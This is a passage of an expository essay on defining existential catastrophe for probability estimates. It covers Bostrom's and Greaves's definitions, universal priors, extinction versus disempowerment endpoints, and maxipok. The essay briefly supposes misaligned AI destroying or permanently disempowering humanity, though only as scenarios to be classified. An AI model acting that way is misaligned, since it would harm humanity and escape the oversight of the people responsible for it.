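# Defining an existential catastrophe for a probability estimate: simple definitions against precise ones

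## What it takes to give an existential catastrophe a probability

An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently ruins humanity's prospects, either because everyone dies or because the survivors can never achieve most of what was once possible. Writers on the subject worry mainly about nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and advanced artificial intelligence; the classic natural example is an asteroid impact. Humanity has never suffered such a catastrophe, so nobody can estimate its frequency from past cases, and a person who gives it a probability is stating a degree of belief. The probability of a catastrophe caused by AI is nicknamed P(doom), and estimates of it vary widely. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, a critical commentary on the practice, collects some of them second-hand: roughly 95 to 100 percent from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, 10 to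 20 percent from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, 0 percent from the investor Marc Andreessen, and a mean of about 14 percent among surveyed AI researchers.

Much of that spread must come from different beliefs about the world, but some of it may come from people answering different questions. "What is the chance of existential catastrophe?" has no answer until someone specifies which courses of history count as one.

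Suppose a forecaster gives 4 percent to human extinction, 20 percent to humanity surviving but never getting beyond the Solar System, and 76 percent to everything else. Her probability of catastrophe is 4 or 24 percent depending on whether the definition includes the second outcome, even though her beliefs are the same either way. *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* (Vladimir_Nesov, 2025) discusses this second outcome. Humanity could in principle reach some 4 billion galaxies, so being left with one planetary system is an enormous loss and falls well within the standard definition of existential risk. In conversation, though, people often count it as "non-doom".

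### The vocabulary

A *future* is one complete course that history could take from now on. In one future, a pandemic kills the last human in 2081, and in another, people are still living on Mars in the year 40,000. Estimators assign probabilities to *events*, which are sets of futures. "Extinction by 2100", for example, is the set of all futures in which no human is alive when that year ends. Nobody can list every future in such a set, so the estimator writes a rule, called the *event predicate*, for deciding which futures belong to it. Here the predicate is "no living human on 31 December 2100". The date in the predicate is the *horizon*, by which it must be settled whether the event has happened. Some predicates, such as "humans die out eventually", have no horizon.

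A predicate can fail to match the *intended event*, which is the set of futures the estimator means to capture. If she means "a disaster of this century finishes humanity off", her predicate wrongly excludes a future in which a nuclear winter leaves two hundred survivors whose last descendant dies in 2104. It also wrongly includes a future in which machines regrow humans from frozen cells in 2150.

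A *classifier* is a program that sorts futures by reading a finite part of each one, stopping, and answering yes or no. In a toy version, each future is an endless string of bits, one per year from 2027 onwards, with a 1 if anyone is alive when the year ends and a 0 if nobody is. The classifier for extinction by 2100 stops after reading the 74th bit, which is the one for 2100. Classifiers matter because the practical way to get a probability from a complicated model is to run it many times and count the yes answers. If the classifier answers yes for 300 of 10,000 simulated futures, the estimate is 3 percent.

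The toy example also depends on two unstated choices. The first is an *ontology*, the stock of concepts in which a person describes futures. The example's bits record whether a "human being" is alive, so somebody had to decide whether a scanned brain running on a computer is one. An ontology that contains "uploaded person" will produce different bits from one that does not. The second choice is an *encoding*, the formal language in which she writes hypotheses and predicates and measures their length. The extinction rule takes one line in a language with a ready-made instruction for "everyone is dead", but it might take volumes in a language that can describe only atoms.

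Even a perfect definition of an existential catastrophe would not determine its probability. *Not Even Wrong* cites the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argued that the reference class problem affects every interpretation of probability. Before giving a one-off event a probability, a forecaster has to decide what kind of event it is, and "new technology going wrong" suggests a different figure from "species-level catastrophe". Two forecasters can agree on the exact definition "no living human on 31 December 2100" and still compare that event with different things. Their shared definition ensures only that both probabilities refer to the same event.

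### Bostrom's definition of 2002

The usual starting point is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), and calls those that are both global and terminal "existential". It defines an existential risk as one with a possible bad outcome that "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

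Bostrom's third dimension is probability, by which he means the best current subjective estimate. His example is the first atomic bomb test. Some people feared at the time that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. We now know that physics rules this out, but the test still counts as an existential risk of its day because the outcome had some probability given what was known then. The probability can therefore change as people learn more, but the event must stay the same, or the earlier and later estimates will not be of the same thing.

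The first half of the definition is the easier one, but it has some problems. Bostrom's list of sudden extinctions, which he calls "bangs", includes a badly programmed superintelligence that kills everyone while turning the Solar System into a giant calculator. Such a machine would be intelligent and would come from Earth, so someone applying the definition literally could exclude one of its central cases. He also notes that the category involves a value judgment, because it assumes that being alive is not worse than not existing.

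The second half contains three words that an estimator cannot use as they stand.

The word "permanently" separates existential risks from endurable ones. Bostrom classes a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade as endurable, since humanity could eventually recover, and he classes a temporary worldwide dark age the same way. But a Reich in its ninth year may look much the same whether it has one year left or ten thousand, so whether it is existential depends on a future that observers haven't yet seen.

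Applying the word "drastically" requires a threshold, but Bostrom describes the loss only with adjectives. In a "shriek", some form of advanced successor civilisation arises but realises only an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a "whimper", the things we value survive to a minuscule degree. He doesn't say whether a tenth of the possible good, or half, would be a narrow band. The loss in Nesov's Solar System case is drastic if one counts galaxies, but much less obviously so if one counts whether the people alive at any time lead good lives.

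"Potential" may be the hardest of the three because it concerns what could have happened, while a future is a record of what does happen. Imagine two futures in which humanity stays on Earth for as long as Earth lasts. In one, people were free to leave but preferred to stay; in the other, an early mistake had made leaving impossible. A coarse description would be the same for both, but only the second is a catastrophe by Bostrom's wording. A predicate for loss of potential therefore needs either a very detailed description of each future or some observable sign of the lost possibility. The word also relies on a particular set of concepts. Bostrom's "crunches" are cases in which human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity", and a reader who has no use for that concept, or does not think the development desirable, will classify those futures differently.

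Philosophers have since looked for better wordings. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* surveys the candidates, including definitions based on loss of expected value instead of loss of potential. To estimate a probability with any of these definitions, we still have to turn it into a rule for deciding which futures count as existential catastrophes.

### Program length and the universal prior

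One response to these difficulties is to write a longer and more careful rule. The argument that this has a drawback comes from algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures how much information a single object contains. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) is a short guide to the field, and the basic idea requires little technical background.

A string of a million zeros can be described completely by the instruction "print a million zeros". For a string that records a million coin flips, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, there is almost certainly no better description than the flips themselves. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. For the zeros, the program needs to specify little more than the number one million. Hutter gives an upper bound of $\log n + 2\log\log n$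 bits for specifying a number $n$, which comes to about 29 bits here, plus a fixed overhead. For the coin flips, $K$ is about a million, because there are far fewer short programs than million-digit strings. Of all million-digit binary strings, fewer than one in a thousand can be printed by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

The *universal prior*, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, turns these lengths into probabilities. Feed a computer a program chosen at random, tossing a coin for every bit. A given program of length $l$ then comes up with probability $2^{-l}$, so every additional bit halves its chance. The prior probability of a string is the total for all the programs whose output begins with it:

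$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-l(p)}$$

Here $U$ is the computer, $p$ is a program and $x*$ is any output that starts with $x$. The shortest programs contribute most of the sum, so $M(x)$ is roughly $2^{-K(x)}$. This is a numerical form of Occam's razor, in which simple strings get most of the probability and complicated ones get a little. One can likewise weight each hypothesis about how history unfolds by the length of the program that describes it.

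All these lengths depend on the machine. The invariance theorem limits the dependence: changing the universal computer alters $K(x)$ by at most a constant, the same for every $x$, which is in effect the length of a translator from one language to the other. A 200-bit translator adds very little to the description of a million coin flips, so the difference can be ignored when compressing files. In a prior it can matter a great deal, at least until evidence overrides it, because each bit is a factor of two. Ten bits shift the odds between two hypotheses by a factor of about a thousand.

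Also, no program computes $K$. Finding shorter and shorter programs gives tighter upper bounds on it, but no general method can confirm that the shortest one has been found.

### The dilemma

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2026, applies this mathematics to the definition of catastrophe. It treats "permanent loss of humanity's potential" as something a program must be able to score, and argues that anyone estimating its probability has three options. The first is to accept ambiguity by keeping the predicate simple, even though it will misclassify many futures and the estimator may calculate the probability of the wrong event. The second is to accept fragility by making the predicate more complex to reduce these errors. Neither computation nor data can supply the extra bits this requires, so they have to come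 from the estimator's own ontology, and the estimate comes to depend on the encoding. The third is to compromise and accept some of each. A theorem in the essay's appendix, roughly that a classifier's error and length cannot both be small, is meant to rule out a fourth option.

The first drawback in the dilemma, "ambiguity", is the error of a predicate, meaning the total probability of the futures it sorts wrongly. The word is unfortunate because even a precisely worded rule can have a great deal of ambiguity in this sense. Decision theory also usually uses the word differently, for situations in which a person cannot settle on one set of odds. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026), for example, concerns a decision-maker who works with a set of prior probabilities because the data cannot distinguish between certain possibilities.

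Under that definition, a rule can sort a vast number of bizarre futures wrongly and still have little ambiguity, if those futures are very unlikely in total. If the wrongly sorted futures have a total probability of 1 percent, they can change the estimate by at most one percentage point. An estimate can also be right by accident, because a rule that wrongly includes futures with a total probability of 5 percent and wrongly excludes another 5 percent still gives the correct number, though for a different event.

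Fragility is how much an estimate changes when the ontology or the encoding changes. The February 2026 essay illustrates this with two imaginary ideal reasoners who use different programming languages. One language has ready-made terms for Yudkowsky's picture, in which a misaligned AI destroys humanity by default. The other suits a recent paper in which Bostrom compares building advanced AI to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Doom takes few bits to state in the first language and many in the second, so the two reasoners start with different priors. The example is hypothetical, and the author does not claim that either man's views amount to a formal language. Bostrom does not commit to a probability of doom in the surgery paper and runs his analysis for values from 1 to 99 percent.

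The argument comes from a forum essay that has not been peer reviewed. Its author claims no new computability theorems, lists the trade-off as one of a few additions of their own, and asks readers for help with a conjecture they could not prove or disprove. They also mention a full paper in preparation, which does not seem to have appeared by early October 2026.

The LessWrong essay's argument deserves a hearing on its own terms because it differs from the common complaint about P(doom). *Not Even Wrong* objects that a subjective probability of doom is unfalsifiable, since no outcome could show that 30 percent was mistaken. The LessWrong essay sets such worries aside and grants the estimator unlimited computing power and flawless Bayesian reasoning, then argues that she fails anyway. If an ideal reasoner fails, the argument goes, ordinary people using rough heuristics must fail too. This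 last step is less clear. The universal prior gives some weight to every computable future, and the theorem measures error with that prior. A human forecaster whose model leaves out most of those futures faces different errors, and possibly smaller ones.

### The asteroid contrast

The author does not think that every probability of disaster is in this position. The essay calls a probability "canonical" if it stays stable across reasonable scientific frameworks given the available evidence. Its example is an asteroid impact large enough to cause extinction. Everyone uses the same orbital mechanics, and routine observations bear directly on the chance of a collision, even though none of them is of the disaster itself. As these observations come in, people who started with different estimates move towards the same narrow range. A disaster can therefore have a canonical probability even if it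 has never happened before. The inhabitants of a planet that had never been hit could still track an approaching asteroid and work out where it was going.

In 2002, Bostrom estimated that a body 1 kilometre or more across strikes Earth about once every 500,000 years, or roughly 1 chance in 5,000 per century. To wipe out humanity, the body would probably have to be larger than 1 kilometre, and more likely 3 to 10 kilometres. Astronomers had then catalogued only a small fraction of the dangerous bodies, but it was clear that each new orbit they worked out would raise or lower the estimate in a way that rival forecasters could accept.

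The contrast is fair, but the asteroid and AI cases differ in both mechanism and event. People agree on how an asteroid would cause a catastrophe, and the event is easy to define because a body of a given size either has or has not struck Earth by a given date. They do not agree on how AI would cause one, and "permanent loss of potential" is hard to define. These two difficulties can occur separately. If the question is whether an asteroid will "permanently and drastically" curtail humanity's potential, the event becomes hard to define even though the mechanism is agreed. Telescope data can be used to estimate the odds of a 5-kilometre impact, but not to predict whether the survivors would rebuild within ten thousand years or to decide whether a slower recovery should count as none. If the question is whether AI will leave no human alive on 31 December 2100, the event is about as clear as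 an asteroid impact, but people still disagree about the mechanism.

The essay treats these as separate problems, a failure of evidence and a failure of definition. It proposes that rivals agree beforehand on observable precursors of catastrophe and on what each would signify, which addresses the problem of evidence. The choice between ambiguity and fragility is a problem of definition, and the asteroid estimate is stable in that respect largely because the event people ask about is modest.

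## Deciding which outcomes should count

An estimator can simplify her definition by asking a narrow question, such as whether anyone will be alive on a given date. But people who worry about existential catastrophe also worry about some futures in which many people survive, so she has to decide which outcomes to count before she writes a rule.

Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, sorts the possible definitions into four approaches, based on extinction, loss of realised value, loss of expected value, and loss of potential. Her definitions apply to events within a future, such as a war or a coup, whereas a probability estimate needs a set of futures. That set can consist of every future in which at least one qualifying event occurs. This works better for some of the definitions than for others.

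### Extinction

The simplest candidate is the extinction of the human species, but Greaves finds two faults in it. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the probability is 100 percent unless the definition specifies "premature" extinction. The boundaries of a species also have no moral importance, since our descendants might evolve or engineer themselves into something other than *Homo sapiens* without anything going wrong. Her improved version is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. Under this definition, people who had settled other planets would count as survivors if Earth became uninhabitable, but an unrelated alien civilisation would not.

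To apply the definition, we have to know whether any minds left behind are intelligent and sentient, and how long humanity could otherwise have lasted. The definition correctly includes a future in which a pandemic kills everyone in 2081 and no other intelligent life replaces them. Futures involving AI are harder to classify. Greaves thinks it need not be a catastrophe if non-sentient machines replace humanity and then create large numbers of beings with good lives.

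Even "extinction" has several meanings, which the philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes in the book *Human Extinction* (2023). In demographic extinction, the population falls to zero. In terminal extinction, humanity disappears and never comes back, and in final extinction it also leaves no successors. Phyletic extinction means evolving into a different species, normative extinction means losing some attribute that matters to being human, and premature extinction means dying out before reaching some important goal. If machines regrow humans from frozen cells fifty years after the last death, the extinction was demographic but not terminal. If the last biological human dies in 2150 and leaves behind a thriving civilisation of artificial descendants, it was terminal but not final. Two forecasters who give different probabilities of "human extinction" may disagree only about whether to include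 such futures.

The extinction approach fails most clearly in futures where people survive in terrible conditions. Greaves's examples include a nuclear war that permanently reduces humanity to subsistence, and a worldwide dictatorship that uses advanced technology to hold power forever. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, add a case that the approach correctly counts as a catastrophe, but for the wrong reason. A totalitarian regime rules for thousands of years, with no chance of escape, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. Most of the damage was done when the regime took over. If that happens in 2060 and the volcano erupts in 5060, the definition "extinction by 2100" excludes this future. Cotton-Barratt and Ord still recommend talking about extinction risk whenever that term will do, because everyone understands it.

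### Loss of realised value

To include bad futures with survivors, Greaves counts any outcome about as bad as premature extinction or worse. This benchmark assumes that premature extinction would be enormously bad, which some people deny. Someone who gives much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness, for example, might need a different one.

The version based on realised value defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value as what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. On this scale, extinction now is worth 0, and we can set the future that would otherwise have happened at 100.

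Applying this definition requires knowing how the whole future turns out, how it would have turned out otherwise, and how good both would be. The definition rightly excludes a dictatorship that looks permanent but falls after ten years without lasting damage. Nobody living under the dictatorship could know that it would fall, but an estimator doesn't need to know, because she can estimate the probability that it will last.

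The definition classifies events poorly when small actions have large and unpredictable effects. In Greaves's example, someone helps a stranger across the road, which changes who is born in the future, and a permanent totalitarian takeover follows a century later. If the definition is taken literally, helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks this result is arguably strange but possibly right.

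This case doesn't affect the estimate, because the future contains a takeover and would count anyway. Futures without any disaster are a bigger problem, because the definition can count them too. Suppose history goes tolerably well and ends up worth 40, but would have been worth 100 if somebody had caught a different bus in 2031. Taking the wrong bus caused the loss of 60 percent of the value, so the definition includes this future even though nothing recognisably catastrophic happens in it. If small accidents often have such effects, many mediocre futures will count.

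Greaves rejects definitions that require the loss to be part of the event itself, because even extinction is bad mainly for what it prevents afterwards. A definition could instead count only losses that follow reasonably predictably from the event. But she argues that once predictability matters, it may be more natural to define the catastrophe by expected value.

### Loss of expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. They wanted the definition to cover a dictatorship from which humanity has a slight chance of escaping. We should clearly try to prevent such a takeover, but if people do escape, the loss was not permanent. We can use expected value to classify the takeover as an existential catastrophe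 without waiting to see whether anyone escapes.

To apply this definition, we need a value for each future and two sets of probabilities, one without the event and one with it. The second set can be calculated in different ways, and Greaves uses a case called Secret Lock-in to show why the choice matters. A dictatorship rules the world, and a resistance movement reasonably hopes to overthrow it. Only the dictator's inner circle knows that AI has made the regime impossible to dislodge. It would be terrible news if the public later discovered this, but Greaves's intuition is that the catastrophe would have happened before the discovery.

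The following example, whose numbers are not from her paper, shows how the two methods differ. There are 1,000 equally likely worlds, all ruled by such a regime. In 100 of them the regime is locked in permanently, and each of those worlds is worth 10. In the other 900 the regime will eventually fall, and each is worth 100. The average value is 91. Convincing evidence of a lock-in comes to light in 90 of the 100 locked-in worlds and, because of forgery or error, in 9 of the other 900.

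Ordinary *conditioning* on the discovery keeps only the worlds in which it happens. Of these 99 worlds, 90 are locked in and 9 are not, and the average value across all 99 is about 18. Expected value has fallen by 80 percent, so the discovery itself qualifies as an existential catastrophe.

With *imaging*, we keep all 1,000 worlds and consider how each would have gone if the evidence had come to light there. Finding a document does not make a regime permanent, so 100 worlds are still locked in and 900 are not, although the evidence is now misleading in those 900. The average stays at 91, so the discovery is not a catastrophe. If we image on the lock-in instead, all 1,000 worlds become locked in and the average falls to 10, a loss of 89 percent, so the lock-in is the catastrophe.

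More formally, imaging on an event $C$ takes the probability of each world where $C$ does not happen and moves it to worlds where $C$ does, according to the chance that each of these would have come about if $C$ had happened. Philosophers use the same operation in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which one choice is evidence of a good outcome without causing it. If $p$ stands for the original probabilities and $p_C$ for the probabilities after imaging on $C$, then $C$ is an existential catastrophe when

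$$E[V, p] - E[V, p_C] > \alpha\,\big(E[V, p] - E[V, p_X]\big)$$

Here $V$ is the value of the future, $X$ is immediate painless extinction, and $\alpha$ is whatever fraction one regards as large. Greaves suggests 90 percent or 50 percent as reasonable values for $\alpha$.

In the example, 100 of the 1,000 worlds contain a catastrophe under imaging, and conditioning adds the nine false alarms, which raises the probability from 10 to 10.9 percent. Greaves does not think her intuition settles the matter. She notes that treating the discovery as a catastrophe would not obviously lead anyone to waste resources, since we plausibly could not make this bad news less likely without also making good news less likely.

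Imaging leaves open how to describe the event. Suppose that expected value was 100 before a dictatorship arose. Imaging on "a dictatorship takes over" lowers it to 91, which is not catastrophic, but imaging on "a dictatorship that nobody can dislodge takes over" lowers it to 10, which is. Yet both phrases describe the same coup in the worlds where the dictatorship is locked in. If we kept adding detail until we had described the entire remaining course of history, its expected value would be its realised value. The two approaches therefore stay distinct only if the estimator chooses an ontology that limits how specific an event may be.

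A definition based on expected value must also specify whose probabilities to use, and from what date. Greaves prefers *evidential* probabilities, which are the ones a given person's evidence supports at a given time. This has an odd consequence for disasters everyone already knows about. If a permanent dictatorship began in 2010, the evidence in 2023 already includes its effects, so it makes no difference to expected value under the 2023 probabilities. One reply is to use the probabilities from just before the dictatorship began.

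Objective chances, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord have in mind, would avoid this. But the chances in fundamental physics are unsuitable because, if physics is deterministic, the actual future always has a probability of 1. We would need a higher-level theory, like the one implicit in President Kennedy's remark that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was between one in three and even. Greaves points out that many such theories exist and that it is unclear which should have priority.

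This makes estimating a probability awkward. Under the other approaches, whether a future counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what happens in it and perhaps on what would have happened otherwise. Under this one, it also depends on somebody's probabilities, so two forecasters with different evidence can use the same definition and still estimate the probability of different sets of futures.

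The approach also includes some futures that turn out well. Suppose a regime takes over and has a 40 percent chance of being overthrown, after which humanity would flourish. If the future is worth nothing unless people escape, the takeover destroys 60 percent of expected value. When a loss of half is enough for a catastrophe, the takeover counts in every case, including the 40 in 100 that end well. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would describe each of those 40 as a catastrophe followed by an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly increases expected value. That description is sensible for identifying events worth preventing, but the approach counts too many futures if the aim is to estimate how likely the future is to go badly.

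A single future can also contain two catastrophes. The takeover might reduce expected value from 100 to 10, and losing the last hope of escape might then reduce it from 10 to 1. Anyone who adds the probabilities of separate catastrophes will count this future twice.

### Loss of potential

Most writers define existential catastrophe in terms of lost potential, as Bostrom did in 2002. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) uses the shorter phrase "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". To apply such a definition, we have to know which futures were open before the event and which remain open after. Greaves considers three ways to make this exact.

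Potential could mean the value of the best future that is still possible. This definition works for a regime that can never be overthrown, since its arrival rules out all the good futures. The definition fails if there is a 1 percent chance of overthrowing the regime, because the best possible future is then as good as before. Greaves also doubts that good futures ever become strictly impossible, since a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity atom by atom, even after extinction.

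To exclude such remote possibilities, we have to consider how probable the good futures are. It is then natural to weight each future by its probability, which gives us expected value again.

Another option, the expected value of the future if humanity took the best available course of action, excludes cases that the definition is meant to cover. Some of the scenarios people worry about are bad because we do not expect humanity to act well. For example, if we assume ideal behaviour from everyone under a dictatorship, including the dictator, the dictatorship hardly seems to matter.

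Greaves concludes that "potential", best understood, is equivalent to expected value, and that we might as well talk about expected value directly. She admits that the argument is not conclusive. She considers three readings of "potential" and rejects two, so someone could propose a fourth. The equivalence also seems to lose part of what people mean by "potential". If humanity stays on Earth, the expected value of settling other planets is about equally low whether it has firmly chosen to stay or is unable to leave. Yet many people would say that humanity has lost its potential only if it is unable to leave.

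Greaves prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently destroys a large part of humanity's expected value, calculated by imaging evidential probabilities. She requires the loss to be permanent to exclude cases such as one in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of tortured people this century, after which life returns to normal. The suffering could outweigh all the good in the rest of history, but the concept is meant to cover lasting damage.

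### Lists of outcomes

An estimator could list the kinds of outcome that count as existential catastrophes instead of looking for one property they all share. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, gives four classes, based on whether and how humanity reaches "technological maturity", meaning economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. He uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life of any species.

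*Human extinction* means dying out before reaching maturity. *Permanent stagnation* means surviving without ever reaching maturity, because civilisation levels off, collapses for good, or keeps collapsing and rebuilding. *Flawed realisation* means reaching maturity in a way that permanently limits humanity to a small part of the possible value. Bostrom's example is a rich civilisation of machines that lack consciousness, so nobody enjoys the wealth. *Subsequent ruination* means reaching maturity with good prospects and then permanently losing them.

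Bostrom points out that the first two classes, extinction and permanent stagnation, are purely descriptive, while the other two require value judgments. A descriptive class is easier to apply, but it can include futures that many people would consider good. For example, a future in which ten billion contented people live on Earth for a hundred million years with technology slightly better than ours counts as permanent stagnation. Bostrom also counts all premature extinctions, though he acknowledges that some might be relatively benign under certain theories of value.

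Adding up the probabilities of the classes would be a mistake, because stagnation and extinction overlap if we read them literally. A civilisation that never gets beyond present-day technology will probably go extinct before reaching maturity, when the Sun makes Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years. Bostrom notes that supposedly endless cycles of collapse would also end in extinction. The overlap doesn't change the total set of futures, but anyone who wants a separate figure for each class needs a rule for classifying futures that fit more than one.

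A preprint of October 2026 applies this approach to AI. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, replace the single event with three endpoints. Extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive. Irreversible civilisational collapse means the permanent loss of the capacity needed for a viable human future, even if people survive. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity permanently loses meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and all realistic ways of regaining it, perhaps while remaining numerous and prosperous. The existential event is the union of the three, so a future counts if it reaches at least one:

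$$E = E_{\text{bio}} \cup E_{\text{civ}} \cup E_{\text{agency}}$$

The paper does not estimate any of these probabilities. Its main contribution is to separate claims that people tend to confuse. Evidence that AI could wreck the world economy does not show that civilisation would never recover, and evidence of permanent collapse does not show that everyone would die. The paper also distinguishes an outcome from its probability. If survivors have a 1 percent chance of recovery and do recover, the collapse was not irreversible. Whether a future counts under the paper's definition therefore depends on what happens, not on anyone's expectations, which makes the definition better suited to a probability estimate than the one Greaves prefers.

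The union also makes the arithmetic clearer. Suppose an estimator thinks that, given some dangerous AI development, there is a 95 percent chance of avoiding extinction, a 90 percent chance of avoiding irreversible collapse and an 80 percent chance of avoiding permanent disempowerment. Multiplying these gives a 68 percent chance of avoiding all three, and so a 32 percent risk of at least one. But multiplying assumes that the three are independent, which Sienicki and Sienicki warn against. The risk is 20 percent if extinction and collapse only happen in futures where people also lose their influence for good, and 35 percent if no two of the outcomes ever occur in the same future. The estimator therefore needs to say how far the outcomes overlap.

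Another common shortcut is to multiply the chance of a global disaster by the chance of failing to recover from it. With a 10 percent chance of disaster and a 20 percent chance that it leads to one of the endpoints, the result is 2 percent. This omits futures in which, without any disaster, people gradually hand over decisions to AI systems and eventually cannot take them back. If the probability of those futures is 5 percent, the total is 7 percent.

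The extinction endpoint is fairly precise, but only because it refers to a biological species. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that anyone who thinks successors could carry on humanity's prospects would have to revise it. The other two endpoints are less precise because their definitions depend on the words "permanently", "viable", "sufficient", "meaningful" and "realistic". Sienicki and Sienicki give no general threshold for the loss of civilisational capacity, and they describe their 0-to-1 scale for human agency as uncalibrated. They count a collapse as existential only if it destroys or drastically curtails humanity's long-term potential, so their definition keeps the hardest part of Bostrom's original wording.

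So the union defines extinction precisely but the other two outcomes vaguely. If an estimator puts most of her probability on disempowerment, splitting the event into three will do little to clarify what her total means, but it will show readers which part depends on the vague terms.

### Measuring the loss by degree

All these proposals divide futures into catastrophes and everything else. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi, questions whether that division is a good guide to action. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI, published the paper. MacAskill and Assadi criticise Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, which recommends maximising the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

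MacAskill and Assadi imagine that terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1 percent risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but its permanent authoritarian controls would make civilisation 5 percent less valuable at all future times. Maxipok favours the world government. To see why they think this is wrong, let $P$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and $K$ the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. The subscript $b$ refers to doing nothing and $x$ to taking the action. Treating catastrophe as worth nothing, the change in expected value is

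$$(P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b)$$

If an undamaged future is worth 100, the first term is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the second is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The world government reduces the probability of catastrophe from 1 percent to zero but makes the future 4 units worse overall. The probability of catastrophe does not reflect the second term.

The yes-or-no concept would lose little if almost all likely futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and argue against it. One argument for Dichotomy is that any decent civilisation will eventually discover what is good and do it. They reply that an immortal dictator might discover what is good and not care. A second argument is that value has an upper limit that most surviving civilisations would nearly reach. But there seems to be no limit to how bad things can get, so futures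 would still vary widely. A third is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than the alternatives. They are agnostic about this, but even if it is true, different groups might control different parts of space. If the group that uses resources best controls 30 percent of them, the future could have about 30 percent of the possible value.

Bostrom has said that the concept is less useful if plausible futures vary continuously in quality, so this is partly a dispute about what the future is likely to contain. In a reply to *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of the paper, Owen Cotton-Barratt defends a weaker form of Dichotomy. He suspects that most ways of locking in a worse future would leave it with less than 10 percent of the value it could have had, and so would count as existential catastrophes anyway. He accepts that there are exceptions, such as dividing the universe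 equally between a civilisation that uses it well and one that does not. He also argues that maxipok is a rule of thumb and should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules, so one example in which it fails does not show that people would do better without it.

Another commenter points out that countries can coordinate more easily around the yes-or-no version. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values should shape the future.

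Someone persuaded by MacAskill and Assadi could report two quantities instead of one. Forethought's *Better Futures* does this by separating "Surviving", the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, from "Flourishing", the expected value of the future if we survive. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of extinction and expects an ideal future otherwise, while another is certain we will survive but expects a future worth 60 percent of the ideal. The second forecaster gives a lower probability of catastrophe but also a lower expected value, 60 percent of the ideal compared with 90 percent. Reporting both quantities makes it clear that the first forecaster is worried about extinction and the second about how good the future will be if we survive.

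If a loss of half the value counts as a catastrophe, two almost equally good futures can fall on opposite sides of that line, so that only one of them counts. A graded measure reduces this problem because a small difference in value makes only a small difference to the result.

But the estimator now needs a value for every kind of future, not just a decision about whether it counts as a catastrophe. Two people may agree that a permanent dictatorship is an existential catastrophe but disagree about whether it would have 1 percent or 20 percent of the value of a good future. That disagreement wouldn't affect their answers to a yes-or-no question, but it would change their estimates on a graded one. Observation couldn't settle it either, because we can check whether anyone is alive on 31 December 2100 but not whether the future has 60 percent of the value it could have had.

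## Writing a simple definition and testing it on possible futures

The easiest rule to check is one about something people can count. To write one, an estimator has to choose a quantity, a threshold and a date, as in "fewer than 5,000 humans are alive at some time before 2100". Two people with quite different values could apply this rule and get the same answers. But it ignores much of what the definitions based on value and potential are meant to cover, and the estimator can find out how much that matters only by testing the rule on particular futures.

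Many published estimates omit this step. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard. Some concern human extinction, some concern a lesser disaster such as the collapse of civilisation, and some do not address severity.

Authors who do set a threshold choose different ones. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the field, gives two examples for the broader term "global catastrophe". Bostrom and Milan Ćirković proposed ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation uses the death of a tenth of the world's population. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed between 1 and 5 percent of the world's population, and the lowest estimate of the toll is about 17 million, so it was a global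 catastrophe by Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold but not by the foundation's.

### The tournament's definitions

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) used two of the best-known simple definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute organised the tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included experts on the various risks and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions over short periods, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

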